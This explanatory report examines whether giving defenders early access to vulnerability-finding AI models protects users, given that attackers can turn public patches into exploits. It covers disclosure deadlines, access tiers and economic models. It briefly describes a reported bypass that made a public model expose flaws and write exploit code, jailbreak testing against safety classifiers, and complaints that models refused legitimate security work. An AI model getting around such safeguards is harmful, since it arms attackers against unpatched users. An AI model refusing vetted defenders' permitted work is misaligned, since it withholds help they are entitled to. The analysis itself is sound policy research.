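# Does giving defenders an AI model first protect users from exploits built from security patches?

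## Why a security fix can help attackers, and what staged release promises

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, for instance to read private files or take control of a machine. An exploit is working code or input that does this. Software makers release patches, which change the program to remove the flaw. A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it.

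Since April 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early or less restricted access to models that are very good at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. This form of staged release is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers have equally capable tools. But patches are public, so an attacker can study one to learn where the flaw was and then attack machines that haven't installed the patch. Better tools for defenders also mean more patches for attackers to study.

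### One vulnerability, day by day

This example follows a flaw in an open-source web browser, whose code anyone can read. The dates are illustrative, but two of the intervals come from measurements.

The flaw sits in the code for years. Until a fix is available, it is a zero-day, and an attacker who finds it can use it against every user, even those who install every update. On day 0 a researcher finds it first and reports it privately to the browser's developers, who add a fix to the public source code on day 40. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning the developers have fixed it but it remains on machines without the fix. That is still almost every machine, because ordinary users do not run the code in the repository and wait for the next update, which ships on day 59.

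The 19 days in between are the release gap. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the median for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. Those fixes shipped in February and March 2026, and Firefox has since moved to weekly updates.

The installation lag comes next, and it differs from machine to machine. One home user restarts the browser on day 60, the day after the update ships. A company that tests updates before putting them on staff computers installs it on day 102, 43 days after the update ships. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024, according to the Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The patch gap is the release gap plus the installation lag, which comes to 20 days for the home user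 and 62 for the company.

Whether either of them is in danger depends on when an attacker gets a working exploit. A machine's n-day window is the time when such an exploit exists and the machine still lacks the fix.

| Machine | Exploit ready on day 41 | Exploit ready on day 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer, updates on day 60 | 19 days exposed | never exposed |
| Company computer, updates on day 102 | 61 days exposed | 32 days exposed |

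An attacker who needs a month to build an exploit is too late to attack the home user. If the attacker needs only a day, both users are exposed, and the home user stays exposed for 19 days, nearly all of them before there is any update to install.

Some products have a further delay. A chip maker may pass a fix to a phone maker, which then has to build it into its own software. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, points out that phone users don't have a fix until they download and install the update.

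Makers of closed-source software, by contrast, publish no source code, so a fix usually becomes visible only when the update ships, and the patch gap is nearly all installation lag. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, as one of the faster examples. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Many owners are far slower. The WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft had released the relevant patch. The attackers used a leaked exploit and didn't need to study the patch, so the case is evidence only about slow installation.

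### What attackers can learn from a fix

Patch diffing means comparing software before and after a fix to learn what the vulnerability was. This is easy with open-source code. Suppose the new version adds a check that input fits into the memory set aside for it. A reader can then infer roughly what sort of input would cause trouble in the old version. Developers often also add a regression test, a small input that confirms the flaw stays fixed, and this can supply most of a proof of concept. A proof of concept triggers the vulnerability, often only by crashing the program. Getting from a crash to control of the machine is a separate and usually harder job. Xiao and colleagues removed the regression tests from the patches in their experiments, which made the task harder than the one a real attacker would face.

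A patch for a compiled program reveals less, because the vendor ships machine code without the variable names and structure that make source code readable. An attacker can still compare the old and new files to see which functions changed, and use standard tools to reconstruct an approximation of the source. The vendor's advisory also helps, since it normally states the flaw's type and severity.

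Building an exploit from a patch used to be slow work for a few specialists, which gave users time to update. When Citrix fixed the flaw known as Citrix Bleed in 2023, a public exploit took about two weeks to appear. AI models have since done comparable work in hours.

### Disclosure deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the maintainer about a vulnerability privately and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning behind the deadline to an economic model by Arora and others. In that model, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make them do so promptly.

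Ninety days became the usual deadline for a vendor to patch a reported flaw. From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, then held back the technical details for 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. If a vendor patched on day 47, for example, the details were published on day 77. Trail of Bits, a security firm, follows the same terms in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic has also allowed 90 days, with a 45-day wait after a patch, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for reports made before 1 January 2027. Both Project Zero and Anthropic cut the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

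The extra 30 or 45 days delay only the researcher's write-up. The patch is already public, and anyone can compare it with the previous version. Landolt and colleagues list the conditions under which the arrangement works: attackers do not already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions. Two prominent finders of vulnerabilities evidently agree, because both rewrote their rules in November 2026.

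Project Zero dropped the 30-day allowance. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that attackers can now work from a patch so fast that assuming no delay is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model", and that the allowance could give a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Under the 90-day limit, if a vendor takes 83 days to release a fix, its users have one week to install it before publication, down from 30 days. If the vendor takes 47 days, they have 43 days, more than under the old rule.

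Anthropic followed three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors that receive a report in January 2027 or later 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's reasons are that models can now help write fixes, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing full details, but for 30 days instead of 45. So the two organisations disagree about whether holding back the write-up still helps. Silvanovich's argument seems right for attackers with a capable model, but a detailed explanation probably still saves a good deal of work for those without one.

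### The case for letting defenders go first

Attackers have a shorter job than defenders. They must find a flaw, build an exploit and strike. Defenders must find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues argue that if both sides get the same model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still tends to finish first because the defender's slow last step depends on users.

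A developer cannot avoid this problem by releasing only the model's defensive abilities. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists defensive abilities beside the attacks they also serve, and the overlap is almost complete. Vulnerability detection works on other people's systems as well as one's own, and skill at writing patches carries over to writing exploits. The developer must instead decide who gets the model and when.

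Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their first access to a capability and attackers' access to an equal one. If defenders find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto machines within that time, attackers who later acquire the same tool won't find the flaw on those machines. Anthropic made this case when it launched a defenders-first programme in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and predicts that similar abilities will soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

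The policy argument is a little older than the programmes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) called the approach "differential access" and proposed tighter control as models grow more dangerous, from open promotion through managed access to denial by default. Even under denial by default, a few defenders would get the model, because attackers may still steal it, build their own, or use an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If developers had withheld the model from everyone, defenders would be unprepared when attackers got one.

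Releasing a model in steps goes back further still, to OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it published successively larger versions over nine months and studied the effects. When it released the largest, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and offered the exercise as a test case for developers of more powerful systems. It also conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that two Brown University graduate students had replicated GPT-2 that August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. Later proposals focused less on the size of the model and more on who may use it and on what terms. GPT-2 is only a partial precedent, because the delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to watch for harm, and the public had nothing to install in the meantime. Delaying the release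 of a vulnerability-finding model protects users only if defenders use the time to get fixes onto machines.

### The objection

Defenders with early access to an AI model use it to find vulnerabilities, then release patches that attackers can read. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) point out that, under defenders-first programmes, a published fix can show attackers what to target before users have it.

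The number of patches has grown. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that in May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* connected the expected surge to vendors using restricted models on their own products. In July Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record for one month. That total does not distinguish flaws found through early access from others, and many may be useless to an attacker, but organisations still have to test and install the updates. An organisation that already took 43 days over a critical patch is unlikely to get faster when there are several times as many, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre (2026) identifies organisations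 that patch infrequently or irregularly as the ones at significant risk.

The objection is strong because attackers can benefit from the restricted model's output without using the model themselves. Working out a flaw from a patch that reveals its location is generally easier than finding an unknown flaw in millions of lines of code, so a weaker model may be enough. Ament and colleagues did this against Firefox with an open-weight model. A developer could therefore keep its best model from attackers for a year and still give them a steady stream of leads through other people's patches.

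Defenders can reasonably reply that leaving a flaw unfixed is also dangerous. If attackers would have found the browser flaw themselves on day 200, they would have had a zero-day, with no patch for anyone to install, and the careful home user would have been as exposed as the slow company. Compared with that, the company's 61 days of exposure after an early fix look acceptable. But if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, the fix caused that exposure. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often attackers would have found flaws on their own. Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common, which favours fixing early, but it gives no figure.

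A head start can also run out before the fixes exist. By late May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the limit on progress. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches yet. Until a flaw is patched, attackers have no patch to build an exploit from, but users aren't protected, and the flaw will still be there when attackers obtain a comparable model.

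For any one machine and any one flaw, the dispute can be put as whether the machine has the fix before attackers can build the exploit. Researchers can, at least in principle, measure both dates.

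## How developers have restricted access to their strongest models

A developer's access rules determine which defenders get a head start and affect how long it lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI started with different ideas about whom to admit, but by October 2026 their rules looked much alike. The public could use models of this strength with safeguards on, and people who proved that they did security work could have some safeguards reduced.

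### Anthropic's chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, which eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It invited open-source maintainers to apply for access but mentioned no other way to get it.

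The list makes sense if the aim is to reach as many machines as possible. A fix to Windows can protect every machine that installs it, so a week spent scanning Windows for flaws probably does far more good than a week spent on one company's network. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the April group, including power, water and healthcare. Many of them supply code that other organisations rely on.

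Glasswing now had about 200 members, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "healthcare" means thirty hospital groups or a couple of firms that write hospital software. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had reached at most about 0.1% of them.

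### OpenAI's open applications

OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a small set of organisations could use models that refused fewer security tasks. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria, and to automate them over time.

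That openness applied mainly to the lower tiers, where existing models refused approved users' requests less often. Only the highest tiers had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to help with more sensitive work, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code. Defenders use that skill to study malware, and attackers need it to study patches for closed-source software. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of vetted firms and researchers, so the top of its programme was fairly similar to Glasswing.

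*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next general model. The public version, with default safeguards, is meant to refuse to write exploits for published vulnerabilities (n-days). Vetted users can have the model write one to check that a patch works. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also carry out authorised tests against live systems, and OpenAI offered it first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

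OpenAI has since grouped its cyber models, scanning tools and partnerships under the name Daybreak. Its June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), added a scheme that lets security firms build GPT-5.5 into their own products. Customers benefit from the model, but only the firms can prompt it directly. The month before, OpenAI had made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

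By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is roughly ten times Glasswing's June membership, although one organisation may have several workspaces and the total includes every Daybreak tier. A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to approve a whole category of users in advance rather than choosing partners one at a time. Every verified US government body, from federal agencies to tribal governments, would be approved for Daybreak's standard tier at half price.

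### When the public got the same models

Models about as capable as Mythos Preview may have reached the public much sooner than Anthropic's plan suggested. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, a little over two weeks after Glasswing began. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who said it was roughly on par with Mythos. Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. OpenAI said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5 and was not meant to be much more capable. If both statements are right, the public had access in April to a model close to Mythos Preview in ability, though safeguards restricted the use of its attack skills.

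This inference is based on one unnamed source and a developer's description of its own product, and it held only for the preview. The full GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released in June, turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on a test called ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic first made a Mythos-class model generally available on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests tried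 to get around them.

People try to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts or other techniques called jailbreaks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief trial. Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for this purpose and knew of no other developer that had. That is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, even though Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the preceding month.

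Glasswing members got the new model on the same day as the public, but they had already had nine weeks with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered about as strong or slightly weaker. After 9 June, the classifiers kept ordinary Fable 5 users from having the same abilities as Glasswing members. A head start that depends on classifiers can last for years or end with one good jailbreak.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 point out several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the vetted defenders. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the demonstration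 it had seen involved minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The government let selected users back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026), and a set of US organisations regained access. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Those partners could presumably use Mythos Preview instead, because the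 order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

OpenAI also limited access to its strongest model of the summer at first, with a shorter delay before wider release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the company's safety rules, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even that wait annoyed customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

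OpenAI set a separate timetable for Astra's advanced cyber abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to Daybreak's standard tier later. For everyone else, OpenAI used several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers look for misuse that the model does not refuse, and OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. It also monitors Astra's own conduct whenever the model uses tools (*Safety overview*, 2026), because a model with these skills could do damage without a malicious user.

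### What vetting unlocks

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of reduced safeguards with three levels. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
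| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, but demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

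Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can now apply for a successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April. To qualify for a higher tier, a penetration-testing firm must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. It must also attest that it runs background checks and that its staff use devices it controls. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working.

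Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. The security news site The Hacker News reported the results in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). For users without vetting, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 tasks. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

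Defense Access therefore unlocks very little of what this benchmark measures, which is presumably why Anthropic can offer it to individuals after a two-day check. For users with Red Team Access, the safeguards made no difference on these tasks, so Anthropic depends on having vetted the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. The benchmark does not measure how often Defense Access interferes with ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests blocked by mistake.

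Daybreak has a similar jump between its two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the standard tier, removes the automated filters around OpenAI's general models, but the models still refuse some work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained for security research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how often the models answered requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%. The previous cyber model answered 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

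The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI measured only whether the model was willing to answer, while Anthropic's benchmark also measured whether it completed the task. But both companies now admit many people to a tier that blocks most attack work, and fewer to a tier that allows it. The clearest remaining difference is that OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, while Anthropic's two higher tiers accept only organisations. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful.

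Both developers also share the benefits of a model without letting customers prompt it. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when a product returns only a patch or an alert. That seems right about direct misuse, but limiting the output in this way does not stop attackers from studying the resulting patches.

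### Who should be included

In June Axios called the two developers *cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies have a commercial reason to want access, since a rival with a stronger model may find flaws and build products that companies without it cannot match. Axios also noted that restricting access lets the developers earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the public, as the developers consider stock market listings.

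The developers reply that they want many more defenders to have these tools and are widening access as their safeguards improve. Their record mostly supports this, since Anthropic went from a list of partners to an application form in six months. But the developers still decide who qualifies. OpenAI prefers objective criteria, which make its decisions more predictable, though it writes those criteria itself. The US government also influences who gets access, which is a problem for defenders in other countries. A foreign power company that had built its security work around Mythos 5 would have lost the model overnight in June. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

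Large vendors have the best claim to early access for finding flaws, because their fixes can protect so many people. Small open-source projects have a decent claim too, since large products often contain their code. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which OpenAI cites, found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. A better bug-finder helps a team that small but also adds to its work, because someone has to read all the reports, and many are false alarms.

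In response, OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits. The program pays security researchers to check the findings and prepare fixes before passing them to maintainers. More than 30 projects had signed up when it began in June, and 65 have now joined, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for its models to support similar work. Credits help with scanning and drafting patches, but volunteer maintainers may need time to review the patches more than they need credits.

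Hospitals and utilities often can't repair the software they run, even if a model shows them the flaw, because most of it comes from outside suppliers. They have to wait for the supplier's patch, test it and find a time to restart equipment that people depend on. Programmes that give suppliers access first add to this work.

OpenAI argues that these organisations need the strongest tools too. In September it committed $1 billion, to be used within six months, to subsidised access and training for groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI is also using the offer to recruit future customers, though that doesn't make the help less useful. It had already given US water utilities free credits and technical help after attackers struck several water systems. Utility staff used the tools to review code and system settings and to confirm that fixes worked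 while the water kept running.

Anthropic prefers to reach hospitals and utilities through the security products they already use. It also points out that its public models can patch known problems and sort through security alerts without special approval, and it recommends Defense Access for most critical infrastructure operators. This is a fairly good reply to the charge of exclusion. Hospitals are rarely slow to patch because they can't build exploits, so admitting them to the top tier would do little to shorten their patch gap. Help with testing and installing updates would probably do more, as would warning before a supplier releases a large batch of them.

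## Models of the race between patching and exploitation

A restricted release helps users only if finding and fixing more flaws makes them safer. More than twenty years ago, when people found most flaws, researchers were already disputing whether it does.

### Whether to look for flaws at all

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla considers someone who is the first to discover a flaw in widely used software and can either tell the vendor or keep quiet. If the discoverer tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers learn of the flaw and use it against people who haven't installed the patch. The damage they do is the public cost. If the discoverer keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But an attacker may find the same flaw and use it in secret until someone notices. The damage done in that time is the private cost. The vendor then releases a patch, and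 users bear the public cost too.

Let p be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Telling the vendor lowers the expected damage only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones that follow, p must be above 50%. If they do nine times as much, p only has to be above 10%.

Rescorla looked for evidence about p in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws in one version of a program, they should find fewer as it aged. He found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. This would make sense if the supply were so large that two people rarely found the same flaw. He concluded that the data gave little evidence that finding and publishing flaws is worthwhile, but were too poor to show that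 it is useless.

Christopher Cramer, replying on a security mailing list in January 2004, objected that Rescorla had assumed a very low chance of rediscovery. That estimate depends on people finding flaws in random order. Rescorla accepted that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw the first discoverer kept secret. Two people running the same AI model on the same code probably find flaws in a more similar order than two people reading it by hand.

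AI could therefore raise p, the chance that attackers find the flaw anyway, which favours fixing. It also speeds up exploit-writing, which increases the harm from attacks once the flaw is public and counts against fixing unless p is close to 1. If p is 1, users suffer the public attacks either way, and an early fix spares them the secret ones. Rescorla would still give delay some value, since people prefer harm later to harm now. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by attackers would have to be 12% worse than discovery by researchers to justify disclosure. But he assumed that flaws take years to resurface, and delay is worth almost nothing if attackers get an equal model within months.

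A later game-theoretic model by Canann, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, supports the same conclusion. Disclosure can be the best policy in this model only when attackers can search for zero-days cheaply. Capable AI models make that condition more likely to hold.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built up over 14 years. Other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

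Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found a rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version, published three months earlier, gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox. For Chrome, it had counted duplicates from Google's automated testing and repeat reports by the same person as separate discoveries. They also cite Andy Ozment's earlier estimate of just under 8% for Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

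The table puts these rates into Rescorla's condition, on his simplifying assumption that every rediscovery is by an attacker.

| Estimate | Rediscovery rate | How much worse secret attacks must be than public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.76% | 16 times |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 7 times |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times |
| Ablon and Bogart, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |

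A ratio of 16 is hard to believe for most flaws, because fewer attackers know about a secret flaw and heavy use would expose it. That ratio is more plausible for a flaw that spies would use quietly against a government ministry.

Both studies probably understate rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the group's stock was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured only how often flaws became public. A flaw that a rival intelligence agency found and kept secret would therefore count as undiscovered. Herr and colleagues had a similar problem, since people who intend to use a flaw don't report it to the vendor. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that people who hunt flaws for private use look for different flaws and use different methods from people who publish. Those differences may shrink when both groups use similar AI models. Duplicate findings in programmes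 such as Glasswing are a better guide to current rates of rediscovery.

### Why installation matters most

Early economic models focused on getting vendors to act. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a deadline whose length affects both how fast the vendor writes a patch and how good the patch is. A restricted AI release puts less definite pressure on vendors, because nobody can tell them exactly when attackers will catch up.

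A prompt patch may protect few people if most are slow to install it. *Network Security*, a model by Choi and others, starts from this problem.

Lohn and Jackson (2022) modeled the race between patching and exploitation in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They fitted separate curves to historical data on how long people take to write patches, install them and build exploits. In their data, half of machines had a typical patch after about 100 days, and half of vulnerabilities had an exploit within 50. Multiplying the chance that a machine is unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists gives the share of machines that attackers could break into. In their companion paper, that share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

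They then changed one input at a time to represent better technology.

| Change | Exposed machines on day 100, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Patches written instantly | About 20% fewer |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% more |
| Patches and exploits both written instantly | 30% more |
| Patches installed five times faster | Several times fewer |

The report gives a decrease of "400 percent" for the last row. That is impossible, but it presumably means a fall to a quarter or a fifth. The third row matters most for AI. If both sides can write code instantly, attackers gain because users still take months to install the patch. About half of machines are then exposed on day 100, compared with roughly 38% in the baseline.

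These figures apply only to the 22% of vulnerabilities in the data that became public before a patch existed. Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor normally has a patch ready before the vulnerability becomes public. Writing patches faster therefore helps even less after disclosure, though it can still shorten the private period beforehand.

Lohn and Jackson also asked whether a better search tool would eventually run out of flaws to find. They assumed that the discovery rate falls as t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching and a larger α means a faster decline. The total number of flaws found approaches a limit if α is above 1, but if α is below 1 it keeps growing until the software has none left. They used an α of 3 for simple fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and 0.4 for a crowd of human bug-hunters. With their other estimates,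 the fuzzer would find about 43 vulnerabilities in total, nearly all within a few months. The humans would find roughly 100 in the first year and another 55 in the second.

They concluded that faster tools are good for defence, because a vendor can use them to fix most of the flaws they would find before release, while more persistent tools may do more harm than good. The second conclusion is doubtful if attackers will soon have equally persistent tools, since they could find the flaws anyway. But if AI models search more like people than like fuzzers, several months of early access won't be enough to remove every flaw from a large program, and attackers who get an equal model will find some that defenders missed.

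### Giving defenders the better tool

It is still unsettled in theory whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Some newer models cover narrower cases, in which defenders get a better tool first or vulnerability discovery speeds up without faster repair.

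Landolt and colleagues model a developer that chooses a release schedule, after which a defender and an attacker compete in rounds over a set of flaws. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. For most steps, the quality of a side's AI model determines its chance of success. The attacker can build an exploit from a flaw it discovers itself, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. An attack's damage is proportional to the share of unpatched machines.

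In this model, giving both sides the new AI at once doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. Giving it to the defender first helps across the range of inputs that Landolt and colleagues tried. This partly answers the objection that patches reveal flaws, because the attacker in the model can use patches too.

But the attacker in this race model uses the previous generation of AI to turn patches into exploits. If that older AI is already good at this, the defender's better AI gives no protection at that step, and the Firefox work by Ament and colleagues suggests that an open-weight model can be good enough. The race model's inputs are also uncertain, since they came from a panel of language models used in place of human experts. It also assumes that the share of patched machines rises in a straight line to 100%, which leaves out machines that stay unpatched for years.

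*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) focuses on how quickly companies can repair flaws. Suppose a company can repair 100 flaws a month and currently learns of 40. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the company can still repair them all, but if AI triples it, the company learns of 120 and its backlog grows by 20 a month. Faghani adds that overloaded staff get worse at identifying urgent flaws, so a dangerous one may wait behind several harmless ones.

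Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with flaws discovered up to ten times faster than normal. At eight times the normal speed, in a network with a few highly connected hubs, the final risk score was 0.66 when the organisation doubled its repair capacity and 0.83 when it instead weakened the connections through which an attack could spread. This seems to conflict with the paper's abstract, which suggests that separating systems can do more than faster repair in such networks. The simulation treats only known flaws as dangerous, so it leaves out the main benefit of early discovery, which is removing flaws that attackers would otherwise find.

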